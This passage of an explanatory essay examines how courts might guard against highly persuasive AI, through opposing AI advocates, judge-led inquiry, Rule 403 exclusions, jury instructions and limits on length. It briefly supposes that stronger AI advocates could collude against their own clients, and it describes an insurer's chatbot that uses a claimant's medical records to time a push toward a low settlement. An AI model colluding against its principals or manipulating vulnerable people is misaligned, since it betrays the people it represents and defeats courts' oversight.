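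The lawyer wants to ask the questions the plaintiff is most likely to fail, provided that failing still looks just bad enough to turn the judge against her. These are not the questions that best separate honest plaintiffs from dishonest ones. When he pushes the test that far, a failure leaves the judge evenly balanced between the two sides, so ruling against her is wrong as often as it is right. With the same evidence gathered, the total number of errors stays the same, but more of them go against plaintiffs who deserved to win.

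Both parties also search less for evidence, which leaves the judge with less of it when deciding the case. The plaintiff has less reason to search because good evidence is less likely to win her the case, and the defendant can attack her testimony instead of finding the missing document.

Re-examination repairs much of the damage because the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the follow-up question that the cross-examiner avoided. A cross-examiner who expects this sticks to questions that will withstand a follow-up. In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, re-examination cuts the share of honest plaintiffs who fail from 44% to 5%, though the share of dishonest ones caught also falls, from 85% to 55%. The judge is right 76.8% of the time with no questioning, 73.7% with cross-examination alone, and 77.4% with both. In a second example, where questioning more readily suggests concealment, even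 the full procedure does slightly worse than no questioning, at 76.0%. These figures are illustrations, not court measurements, but they show that re-examination doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Fluet and Lanzi assume that both lawyers can ask the same range of questions. If an AI supplied the cross-examiner's questions and the other lawyer had no comparable help, the other lawyer might not find the question that would restore an honest witness's credibility, and the trial would become more like one with cross-examination alone. Filtering the questions could limit this. In the American dispute over sexual assault hearings on college campuses, one proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the ones most likely to clarify the case.

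### Setting one AI against another

A good human advocate might match the AI systems measured so far, as the coached debaters did, if the court held both to the same limits on time and length. But much legal work is done in writing in the months before a hearing, when nothing slows the AI down. A human advocate probably couldn't keep up with a hypothetical stronger system either in court or in writing, and the obvious replacement is another AI.

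In the essay *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, the law professor Re (2024) imagines a "perfect adversarial system" in which each side has an AI that makes the best possible case for it. Courts would appoint an AI for anybody who lacked one, a right Re calls an "AI Gideon", and differences in money and talent would no longer matter. Re also suggests that a neutrally tested AI could write a dissent to every judicial opinion and circulate it before the decision, so that judges have to face the best argument against them.

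Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for rival answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges also did better when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive. But a court can't usually arrange all the conditions of the experiment, in which the debaters were evenly matched by design, every question had a right answer, and a program checked the debaters' quotations against the story.

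Both sides would need equal access to AI systems of equal quality. A court that gave poor defendants a cheap model with a small computing budget would repeat the mistake of Philadelphia's flat fees. In the coin model, a side that can search ten times as much as its opponent distorts the verdict even if both use the same system. A public defender's AI budget would therefore have to take into account what the opponent spends, which neither *Gideon* nor the European Court requires.

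The two systems would also need to be real opponents. Two copies of one model may miss the same weakness, and then the judge would never hear of it. A developer might keep both from raising a subject, for example if the case concerned one of its products. Hypothetical stronger systems might even cooperate against the people they represent. Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on somebody wanting each fact to come out, which having two advocates doesn't ensure.

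### When every argument is polished

Even when the opposing advocates are equal and sincere, the judge has to be able to tell a good case from a bad one. Re's optimistic scenario depends on the right answer becoming clear when both sides argue as well as possible. But the two briefs might leave different readers equally confident of opposite conclusions, or each reader might side with whichever brief came first or last.

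Re also raises the darker possibility that argument stops carrying information, so that in a legal system full of persuasive reasoning "there might as well be none at all." At present, a party with common sense and clear law against it struggles to find a respectable argument, and trying is expensive. This keeps many hopeless cases out of court and makes the remaining ones easier to judge. If AI can write an impressive brief for almost any position, easy cases start to look close. Readers learn that a well-reasoned text proves little and start judging by other things, such as who wrote it or who benefits.

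A persuasive argument is evidence only to the extent that it is easier to produce for the truth than for a falsehood. Suppose a persuader is equally likely to argue for the true answer or the false one. By a rough calculation from the success rates in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, winning someone over raises the chance that a human persuader is right from 50% to about 63%, but the chance that an AI is right only to about 53%. These persuaders had no opponent, and Khan's debates suggest that adding one may restore some of the advantage of arguing for the truth. Still, the figures give some support to Re's fear.

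If argument did lose its value, the burden of proof would decide far more cases. Two flawless advocates could leave a jury undecided about almost anything, and then whoever has the burden of proof loses. Prosecutors would struggle to convict guilty people, and the young woman would struggle to win a sound claim. Re mentions some possible remedies, including AI assistants that reduce a stack of briefs to what matters, and judges who rule from the bench after hearing people argue without AI. An assistant that summarises briefs for a judge could also sway the judge, so somebody would have to check it too.

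### Which conditions the opposing advocate needs

The protection an opposing advocate provides depends most on whether it can match or check the persuader. Another AI could do this for systems that have been measured, and perhaps for stronger ones, if the two AIs are close in ability and resources. The gap between them matters more than how able each one is, so a court would have to keep comparing them as new models came out.

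Opposing advocates also need to be held accountable. The theory assumes evidence that the parties can't fake, and courts get it partly by punishing perjury and disciplining lawyers. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the cross-examiner may try to discredit testimony he knows to be complete, which they accept would be unethical and possibly illegal. Punishing an AI advocate would achieve little, so a person or company would have to answer for what the AI told the court and its client. A public defender who persuades a client to plead guilty has usually helped them, but a superhumanly persuasive AI could persuade a client just as easily when the plea was a mistake.

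Courts already impose some limits on speed and reach. A speech in court takes time to deliver, whoever wrote it, and judges can cap the length of a brief. Judges have less control over how many claims people file, and a fair contest is little help if there are more cases than they can hear.

The last condition, that the target can use the protection, applies to both the person who decides and the person with the advocate. An opposing advocate protects jurors better than their own alertness does, because someone points out false claims to them, but they still need to follow the reply. The young woman gets this protection only if her case reaches a courtroom. If the insurer's chatbot persuades her to sign the release in her hospital bed, she will never have an advocate to argue against it.

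## Letting a neutral judge lead the inquiry

Courts can also rely less on advocates by letting the judge lead the inquiry, as in inquisitorial systems. A brilliant lawyer then helps a party less, but much more depends on the judge.

### A judge-led case, step by step

Suppose the young woman's crash happened in Germany and she sues the other driver there. Her lawyer files a written claim that sets out the facts and names a witness or document for each one the driver might dispute. The driver's lawyer replies in writing. The judge must accept any fact that the other side doesn't challenge, even if he doubts it, according to the German law professor Kötz (2003) in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*.

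The judge reads both documents and looks for gaps. Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, reprinted in English in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, requires the court to ask questions and to get both parties to state all the significant facts. If her lawyer forgot to say how long she was off work, the judge should ask. According to a guide from the International Association of Defense Counsel, the judge opens the hearing by telling both sides how he understands the facts so far, and explores whether they can settle.

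If they can't, the judge issues an order that lists the disputed facts and the witnesses he will hear on each. He leaves out anyone whose evidence couldn't change the result, and he may start with whichever issue could end the case. In Kötz's example, a buyer who hasn't paid argues that there was no contract, that the goods were defective, and that the seller sued too late. The judge can deal with the time limit first, and if the seller did sue too late, he doesn't need to hear about the goods.

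A witness to the crash first tells the story in her own words. The judge then asks questions to test and fill out her account, pausing now and then to dictate a summary for the record. The lawyers go last and usually ask little, partly because the judge has already covered the main points and partly because a long examination would suggest that he had questioned her badly. They also have little reason to rehearse witnesses, since judges distrust a witness who has spent hours with a lawyer. If the case needs a medical expert, the court normally chooses one. Civil cases have no jury, so the judge decides. According to the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*, the young woman must convince him to a practical certainty that her claim is true, whereas an American jury would only need to find it more likely than not.

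Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) describes criminal trials in countries such as France and Germany, where witnesses are not divided into prosecution and defence and the judge prepares from a file summarising what each witness knows. The judge can also examine whether the facts support a guilty plea. German courts investigate for themselves in child custody and guardianship cases too, but in ordinary civil cases they must rely on the facts and witnesses the parties put forward. Kötz therefore thinks "inquisitorial" is misleading for German civil procedure, which he considers adversarial in its own way.

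### What happens to an advocate's skill

This procedure takes away much of what a skilled trial lawyer does best. She can't rehearse her witnesses, choose the order in which the court hears them, or lead them through a story one short answer at a time. Submitting more material also helps less, because the judge decides which facts matter and ignores the rest. A party with a weak lawyer gets some help, since the judge has to ask about facts the lawyer left out.

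But the judge can't question witnesses sensibly without first learning about the case, and he learns about it from documents that somebody else wrote. Damaska regards this as the main weakness of the method. A judge who has read the file forms a theory of what happened, asks questions that fit it, and finds confirming answers easier to believe. Being aware of this danger reduces it but doesn't remove it. Continental lawyers have mostly responded by trying to keep the file too short for anyone to reach a final opinion just by reading it.

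A skilled persuader would therefore put most of the effort into the opening documents, which suits an AI very well.

### Why rivals might investigate better

Some economists think two partisans will find out more than one neutral investigator, even an honest one. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole attribute this to motivation. Suppose nobody can see how hard an investigator has searched, so her reward depends on whether her findings justify changing the status quo. If she finds evidence for both sides, it cancels out, and she looks as if she had found nothing.

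Suppose a search for either kind of evidence succeeds 60% of the time. If she searches for only one kind, she has a 60% chance of a reward. If she searches for both, her chance of finding exactly one kind is 48%, so the extra work makes her worse off. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each earns a reward by helping one side.

The argument applies less well to a salaried judge who cares about getting cases right. It might not apply at all to an AI investigator whose operator could log every search and check whether it had looked for evidence on both sides.

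Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) gives a different reason, which is that a court can learn from a party's failure to produce proof. Suppose a company and a customer are equally likely to be right. The company finds proof 80% of the time when it is right, and the customer finds proof 40% of the time when he is right. If neither produces proof, the court should rule against the company, which would probably have found some if it were right. The court then errs only when the company is right but has no proof, which happens in 10% of cases. A neutral investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of them wrong, so he errs in 20% of all cases.

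Courts could apply this to AI by expecting more proof from whichever side has the better system. That would work only if courts knew which side that was and neither side could fake proof. A superhumanly persuasive AI, whether one whose persuasiveness has been measured or a stronger hypothetical one, is also unlikely to stay silent when it lacks proof. It would argue instead, and the court would have to notice that it was offering argument in place of evidence.

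### The best exhibits against the average

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against a neutral investigator's lack of bias. In their model, an adversarial court bases its finding on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator averages the evidence. They conclude that neither procedure is always better.

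Suppose, for example, that each piece of evidence about some quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the truth is 0.5. One side gathers n pieces of evidence and shows the court only the highest, while the other gathers m and shows only the lowest. The court takes the midpoint of the two. The highest of n pieces averages n/(n+1) and the lowest of m averages 1/(m+1), so the court's finding averages [n/(n+1) + 1/(m+1)]/2. A neutral investigator's finding averages 0.5 however much evidence she gathers.

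| Pieces gathered by each side | Court's average finding | Court's typical error | Typical error of a neutral with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.500 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.700 | 0.251 | 0.091 |
| 99 and 9 | 0.545 | 0.064 | 0.028 |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from 0.5.)

When the sides are equal, the adversarial court does slightly better than the neutral one, because the middle of a limited range can be estimated well from its two ends. It does much worse when one side is weak. The last row, which is the most relevant to AI, shows that against a competent opponent, a side that gathers eleven times as much evidence moves the finding by only 0.045. Even unlimited searching could not move it by more than 0.05, because no piece of evidence can exceed 1.

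In this model, a much stronger persuader is dangerous mainly when the opponent is weak, and the opponent only has to be competent. This is far more hopeful than the naive-jury model, in which a tenfold advantage turned a 30% case into an 81% one. The results differ because this court compares the best exhibit from each side, while the naive jury counts them all. I expect real judges and juries to do some of both, which is a reason to discourage counting exhibits.

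The result also depends on the evidence being bounded and genuine. When a quantity has no upper limit, such as a business's lost future profits, the highest figure found keeps rising as the search goes on. If the evidence follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the highest of 9 pieces averages 2.8 times the true mean and the highest of 99 averages 5.2 times. A party that can fake evidence doesn't need to search, and can choose a figure more extreme than any real one.

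### Disputes about what the evidence means

In these models, the meaning of a piece of evidence is clear to anyone who sees it, which leaves out most of what a skilled persuader does. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) assumes instead that everyone has seen all the evidence and the parties offer rival interpretations of it. The court tries to pick the interpretation that fits the evidence better.

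If the court never made a mistake, both parties would have to propose the best interpretation, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more accurate proposal. Adversarial and inquisitorial courts would then reach the same result. But when a court sometimes picks the worse interpretation, exaggerating becomes worthwhile. In one example, two pieces of evidence about damages have values of 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best interpretation is 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the award averages 0.362.

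The court is therefore biased towards the plaintiff, whose interpretation is more extreme and fits the evidence less well. The plaintiff also does best by arguing that the evidence is vague, since a vague theory is harder to contradict. The average bias is small, but a real defendant pays either 0.507 or 0.253, neither of which is close to 0.349.

These distortions shrink as the court gets better at judging or sees more evidence. If it can't tell good interpretations from bad ones, its verdict is a coin toss and the parties claim 0 and 1. If Re is right that AI could stop argument from carrying information, AI would push courts toward that outcome. A neutral investigator who interprets the evidence herself avoids the contest, but Froeb and colleagues compare the adversarial court with an ideal investigator who always finds the best interpretation, and a real one would also make mistakes.

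### What the experiments found

Records of real trials don't settle which procedure is more accurate, because researchers rarely have an independent way to know what happened. Differences in laws and legal cultures also make it hard to compare countries. In *A Comparative Law Experiment* (1998), Murray tried to avoid these problems by having Harvard students litigate the same simulated car accident case under American and German procedure, but he cautioned that one simple case couldn't show an advantage for either. Most of the other evidence comes from laboratory games.

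The best-known experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure are those of the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, published in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. According to the summary by Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, they claimed that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and countering bias, and that participants preferred it whichever system their own country used. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, later found, however, that participants associated inquisitorial procedure with accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment, and accepted decisions more readily when the procedure suited the dispute.

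In one early experiment, student judges heard 50 statements about a tavern fight. Half suggested the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence and half suggested he hadn't. The researchers had led some judges to expect guilt. In the adversarial version, two people read out the statements, one for each side. In the "inquisitorial" version, one person read out all of them. Judges who expected guilt found the defendant guilty more often in the inquisitorial version. The other judges' verdicts didn't clearly differ between the two versions.

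Damaska objected that the judges sat and listened in both versions, so the experiment hadn't tested a judge who asks questions. The judges also had to accept every statement as true, which made the exercise more like hearing closing speeches than weighing evidence. And because the case had no correct verdict, judges who resisted the expectation of guilt weren't necessarily more accurate. These objections seem right to me, so we can learn little about judge-led inquiry from the experiment.

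Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead. They had 104 law students buy facts about a case and choose which to pass on to the judge. Some were partisans, who had to win for a client, and others were neutrals, who had to help the court reach a fair decision. When three-quarters of the facts went against a client, a partisan facing another partisan bought 27.5 facts on average, compared with 19 for a neutral paired with another neutral. The neutral pairs passed on facts in the original proportion, with 25% favoring the client, while the partisan pairs raised that share to about 36%.

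That shift helps the judge if the first facts found are unrepresentative, but misleads the judge if they are a fair sample. Overall, the partisans didn't get more separate facts to the judge. When a partisan faced a neutral, the evidence moved about ten points in the partisan's favour, for example from 50–50 to 60–40. The evidence in a judge-led case could be skewed in the same way if one party had a powerful AI and everyone else was trying to be even-handed.

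Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek came closer to the test Damaska wanted in an experiment published in 2000. The party who deserved to lose was hiding a damaging fact. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee only decided the case. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions and the parties were only witnesses. When the party hiding the fact was the only one who knew anything about it, the referee's questions revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had some hint of it, the adversarial version did better.

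In 2004, Block and Parker reanalyzed some of the same data, looking at the cases in which the fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were still more accurate, while adversarial ones tended to split the money, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts. An AI that knows far more than its opponent would create the conditions in which the judge's questions worked best. But the results also suggest letting the weaker side ask questions whenever it has some basis for them.

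Another experiment, with 234 students in Lausanne, looked at costs and behaviour outside court. A "doctor" chose whether to pay for precautions, and a "patient" could sue for 100 points if harmed. Whoever spent more won the trial, except that the party in the right got a head start, worth 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

| Outcome | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
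|---|---|---|
| Spending per litigant, with no chance to settle | 53.1 points | 40.6 points |
| Spending per litigant after settlement talks failed | 74.6 points | 50.9 points |
| Cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors taking care, with no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors taking care, with a chance to settle | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The difference in spending is the clearest result. The difference in care was indistinguishable from chance once the researchers adjusted for what the precautions cost. Careful doctors also won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence about real judges, because the head start was based on the assumption that the judge favours whoever is right. The head start protects people only while persuasion costs both sides about the same. If an AI cut one side's costs to a tenth, that side could make up 70 points by spending 7.

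Together, these results fit Cavallini and Cirillo's (2024) view that neither system is superior and that the two aren't mutually exclusive.

### Finding a neutral who is hard to persuade

Judge-led procedure makes the judge the persuader's target instead of the jury, which helps only if the judge is harder to persuade. The uniform-evidence illustration gives a rough idea of how much harder. If a persuader gets the neutral investigator to overlook the lowest tenth of the evidence, the average of what she considers rises from 0.5 to 0.55. That increase equals the most a persuader could gain from unlimited searching against a competent opponent in an adversarial court.

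A judge who has been won over may also do more harm than a juror who has, because the judge controls the questions and may stop asking the ones that would reveal his mistake. Damaska has the same worry about the file, but here a persuader also knows how to exploit this weakness.

Experienced judges have heard many bad arguments, but they can still be biased. American courts often assume that judges resist bias better than jurors do, and relax the rules of evidence when no jury is present. *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, by Steiner-Dillon, examines this attitude. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported an experiment in which 167 American federal magistrate judges read about a serious injury. Judges who first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded 29% less on average than the others.

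A panel of judges is safer than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. But if the same persuasive brief cuts each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge's 40%. Giving the judges different tasks would help. For instance, one of them could question the witnesses without having read the parties' arguments.

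An AI investigator could check every claim in a long filing, but it might have weaknesses that no human judge has. A party with access to the same model could privately test thousands of versions of its argument and file the one that worked best. If the court used one model for every case, a trick that worked in one case would work in all of them. The AI's report could also sway the human judge, just as an AI summary of the briefs could.

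The court could keep the model secret and have it report checkable facts instead of a recommendation. German procedure already has two other useful precautions. The judge tells the parties early how he sees the case, so the losing side can try to correct him, and the lawyers can ask follow-up questions after he finishes.

### What a judge-led inquiry relies on

Protection depends most on having someone who can check the persuader. Here that is the judge, who doesn't have to out-argue the AI as an opposing advocate does. A professional judge who sets the questions and reads at his own pace can probably cope with the AI systems measured so far, although they were tested on members of the public, not judges. A stronger system, if one were built, might persuade him through the written file alone. The court would then need an AI investigator that was hard to persuade, and people who could tell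 whether it met that standard.

Within a single case, a judge-led system depends less on human limits on speed and reach, because the judge can refuse to hear evidence that wouldn't change the result. But a large number of easily produced claims would do more harm than in an adversarial system, because judges do work that lawyers would otherwise do.

Someone must still be held responsible for false documents. The judge must also be accountable, through written reasons and appeals, because without a jury his mistakes can directly determine the verdict.

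This safeguard requires less of the person it protects than an opposing advocate does. The young woman doesn't need a lawyer who can out-argue the insurer's AI, because the judge should notice what is missing from her case and ask about it. But in an ordinary civil case, the judge can't look for a witness neither side has named.

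## Limiting what may be said to a judge or jury

An opposing lawyer or a questioning judge can respond to a misleading point only after someone has made it. American courts also bar lawyers from making some points at all and limit how long they may spend on the rest. When a lawyer makes a barred point anyway, the judge usually tells the jurors to ignore it, which works less well than keeping it from them.

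### Weighing evidence against the harm it could do

Suppose the young woman's case against the other driver reaches an American jury. Her lawyer wants to show a dozen colour photographs of her leg, taken in the emergency room. The other driver's lawyer objects because nobody disputes the injury.

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time "substantially" outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something that matters (Justia, *2013 US Code*, 2013). Most states have similar rules. The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in, so a photograph, for example, still goes to the jury if its dangers only slightly outweigh its probative value.

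Only unfair prejudice counts against evidence. As UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* points out, any evidence of guilt is prejudicial to a defendant. The prejudice is unfair when the evidence tends to make jurors decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. The photographs would be unfairly prejudicial if jurors blamed the driver because the pictures sickened them.

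The best-known example of this weighing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). After a disturbance involving at least one gunshot, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a gun despite an earlier conviction for a serious crime. Old Chief offered to admit that he had such a conviction, so that jurors wouldn't learn it was for an assault that had badly injured someone. The prosecutor refused and showed jurors the record, and they convicted him on every count.

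The Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should have excluded the record. Justice Souter reasoned that judges should compare a piece of evidence with the available substitutes. Otherwise a party could always try the most inflammatory way of proving a point, since at worst it would have to use a milder one. Old Chief's admission proved everything the gun charge required about his past, and the record added only the risk that jurors would convict him for being a violent man. Souter quoted an earlier opinion which explained that courts exclude such evidence because it can "overpersuade" jurors, so American law recognises that true and relevant information can persuade too much.

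But the ruling covers only proof that someone has a criminal conviction. Prosecutors can usually turn down a defendant's offer to admit a fact and present their own evidence of it instead. Souter thought jurors needed a concrete story before they could take responsibility for sending someone to prison, and that they might hold gaps in the story against the prosecution. "A syllogism is not a story," he wrote. Rule 403 therefore leaves a skilled advocate free to tell the most moving story that the admissible facts allow.

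### Do judges exclude the right things?

Rule 403 works only if judges can predict what will sway jurors improperly. *Evaluating the Prejudicial Effect of Evidence* (Teitelbaum, Sutton-Barbere and Johnson, 1983) tested whether judges can do this and found it doubtful.

Judges seem to be partly right about gruesome photographs. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes experiments by the psychologist Jessica Salerno in which disgust at colour photographs of a murder victim made mock jurors more likely to convict. Black-and-white versions didn't have this effect, though they contained the same relevant information, so a judge could order black-and-white prints and lose very little. Across experiments, gruesome photographs raise convictions only slightly compared with neutral ones. The difference is larger when the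 comparison group sees no photographs, which suggests that some of the effect comes from seeing any picture at all.

The evidence about past crimes gives the judges less support. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, had 1,432 Americans act as jurors in online experiments, most of them about a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. About 56% of those who heard only the admissible evidence found him guilty. The researchers tried five ways of telling other participants about earlier crimes or suspicions, and none clearly changed the result, not even a previous conviction for stealing a customer's bag at the same workplace. Each version had only about 80 participants, so any one of them could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but the five results didn't lean consistently in either direction. Some older experiments did find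 that a criminal record made jurors more likely to convict.

### What lawyers may not do in a closing argument

A lawyer giving a closing argument may draw inferences from the evidence and press them hard, but may not:

- vouch for a witness, by personally assuring jurors that the witness is honest or hinting at private knowledge
- inflame the jury with insults or appeals to prejudice
- rely on facts that nobody has put in evidence
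- ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place, for example by asking how much money they would want for a leg like the young woman's

In *Berger v. United States* (1935), a prosecutor in a counterfeiting case told jurors he knew that a witness could identify the defendant, and complained that the rules had kept him from proving it. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Sutherland wrote that a prosecutor may "strike hard blows" but not foul ones. He reasoned that because jurors expect prosecutors to be fair, they may give a lot of weight to hints of private knowledge that should carry none. He added that the Court might have ruled differently if the evidence of guilt had been overwhelming.

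Courts have relied heavily on that exception. In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), a Florida prosecutor had called Willie Darden, who was on trial for murder, an "animal" who should leave his cell only on a leash, and had said he wished he could see Darden's face blown away by a shotgun. The Supreme Court condemned the speech but upheld the conviction, again by five votes to four, and Florida executed Darden in 1988. The majority didn't think the remarks had made the whole trial unfair, because the evidence was strong, the judge had reminded jurors that lawyers' arguments are not evidence, and the defence had spoken last and used the remarks against the prosecution.

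Appeals judges ask whether misconduct is likely to have affected the verdict, and they have several reasons to call it harmless. They can't measure how much a speech moved the jurors, so they look at the evidence, which is often strong when a jury has convicted. A retrial is expensive, and witnesses may have forgotten what they saw. The defendant also faces a harder test if the defence lawyer didn't object at the time. A prosecutor with a strong case therefore risks little by breaking the rules. Kathleen Ridolfi and Maurice Possley reported in 2010 that California courts had found misconduct by prosecutors, in closing arguments or elsewhere, in 707 cases over 13 years, but had let the outcome stand in 548.

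Objecting has risks too. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the case of John Antonio Poole, whom a Michigan jury convicted after hearing an improper statement that implicated him. An appeals court excused his lawyer's failure to object, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn attention to it. Other courts uphold convictions on the assumption that such instructions work.

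### Telling jurors to forget what they heard

The Supreme Court presumes that jurors follow these instructions, with an exception for some confessions by a co-defendant. Justice Jackson called this assumption "unmitigated fiction" in 1949, according to Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025). The presumption also weakens *Rule 403*, because under the rule's official notes judges should consider whether an instruction would be effective before excluding evidence. A judge who trusts instructions will therefore admit more of the harmful evidence.

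The main review of the research, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts, and instructions to ignore it didn't fully remove the influence. Steblay and colleagues called the remaining effect "small" but "quite robust". When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been illegally obtained. Objecting and losing also had a drawback, because the contested evidence seemed to stand out more once the judge had allowed it.

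Engel and colleagues' experiments show that one very damaging piece of evidence can have a large effect. Some participants heard about an illegally recorded phone call in which the defendant admitted the theft.

| What participants heard | Judge's instruction | Found him guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No phone call | None | 56% |
| Phone call | None | 94% |
| Phone call | Disregard it | 82% |
| Phone call | Disregard it, because the recording violated his rights | 83% |
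| Phone call | Make an effort not to let it bias you, though this is difficult | 75% |
| Phone call | Disregard it, with a $0.50 bonus for matching the majority who never heard it | 75% |

(Percentages calculated from the published odds.)

The simple instruction removed about a third of the phone call's effect, and the two best versions removed about half. A confession is good evidence of guilt, so these jurors were trying to ignore something they had reason to believe. Explaining the defendant's rights didn't help, probably because it gave them no reason to doubt the confession. Sandberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were less likely to convict when the judge called a wiretap unreliable than when the judge called it illegal. This may also be why corrections worked in Costello's conspiracy experiments, since a correction tells people why a claim is wrong.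 A misleading argument that contains no false statement is much harder to correct this way.

Instructions to disregard evidence can also backfire. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that mock jurors awarded more money if they learned that the defendant was insured. The average award was $37,000 when nobody objected to the mention of insurance and $46,000 when the judge told jurors to ignore it. People may resent being told what to think, or trying to suppress a fact may make them keep remembering it.

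Sandberg and colleagues tested a package of remedies on 624 people who read about a shooting in a bar. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned an old conviction, and the judge explained why it didn't count. The participants also promised in advance to disregard improper evidence, and gave advice for future jurors. They convicted less often than participants who received only the standard instruction, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference barely passed a one-sided statistical test, and a comparison of all four groups found no significant difference. The old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was no measurable bias to remove. The package may have helped the defence instead, because its lawyer used it to suggest that the state's case was weak.

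Some jurors don't take in the judge's instruction. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect, and 25% of the mock jurors said they didn't remember receiving it.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that judges, too, were often influenced by information they had ruled inadmissible, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and client, though they ignored some illegally obtained evidence.

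Still, calling instructions useless would be too strong. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) argues that they probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. Stetson University's article quotes Sklansky as saying that they are well known not to work, but Sklansky raises this common view in order to dispute it. Engel's results fit Sklansky's view.

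### Limits on time and length

Federal appeals courts generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, and trial judges can limit the hours each side has. In MCI's antitrust suit against AT&T, the judge gave each company 26 days to present its case, and an appeals court approved this in 1983. Such limits are easy to enforce because a clerk can count the words in a brief without deciding whether it is misleading.

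Equal limits can also hide useful information. In the coin model of a naive jury, when both sides flipped equally often, the jury reached the correct estimate of 30% without a limit. A limit of 300 results each would have raised that estimate to 50% by hiding 400 of the defendant's 700 tails. But when the plaintiff could afford ten times as many flips as the defendant, the jury's estimate rose to 81%, and a limit of 700 results each would have brought it down to 50%, much closer to the truth. Tight limits therefore make most sense when one side can produce far more material than the other.

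### Screening an AI's messages

Applying Rule 403 to a chatbot would mean checking its messages before the user saw them, since telling people to forget them afterwards works poorly. A judge can send the jury out and spend ten minutes on one photograph, but a chatbot replies to millions of people, in about a second each time, so only another program could check everything. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss programs that classify text as manipulative or not. They also warn that an AI can persuade in small steps over a long conversation, and a program that checks each message separately could miss this.

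Screening would also block useful information. Suppose 1% of a million messages are misleading, and the program catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would stop 9,000 misleading messages and 49,500 acceptable ones. A court loses less when it excludes something, because the lawyers can argue about it first and the judge can look for a substitute, as in *Old Chief*. A program could try to substitute too, by rewriting a heated message as a plain list of facts, but long lists of facts seemed to make Hackenburg's AI so persuasive.

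### Banning manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or does so, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

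Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, manipulation can include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, if they lead to significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that used the young woman's medical records to decide when she was in too much pain to argue. But the guidelines exempt persuasion that is open about its aims. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* similarly describes manipulation as hidden influence.

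An insurer's chatbot that said it worked for the insurer and gave only true reasons to settle would probably be allowed, even if its choice of reasons led the claimant to accept too little. A regulator could argue that playing down her likely need for a second operation was deceptive. But it would have to show that this had appreciably impaired her ability to decide, which is hard when every statement was true and she had a week to think. Extending the ban to all unusually persuasive arguments would cover this case, but it would also restrict honest advice and the coaching people seek out to lose weight or learn a skill.

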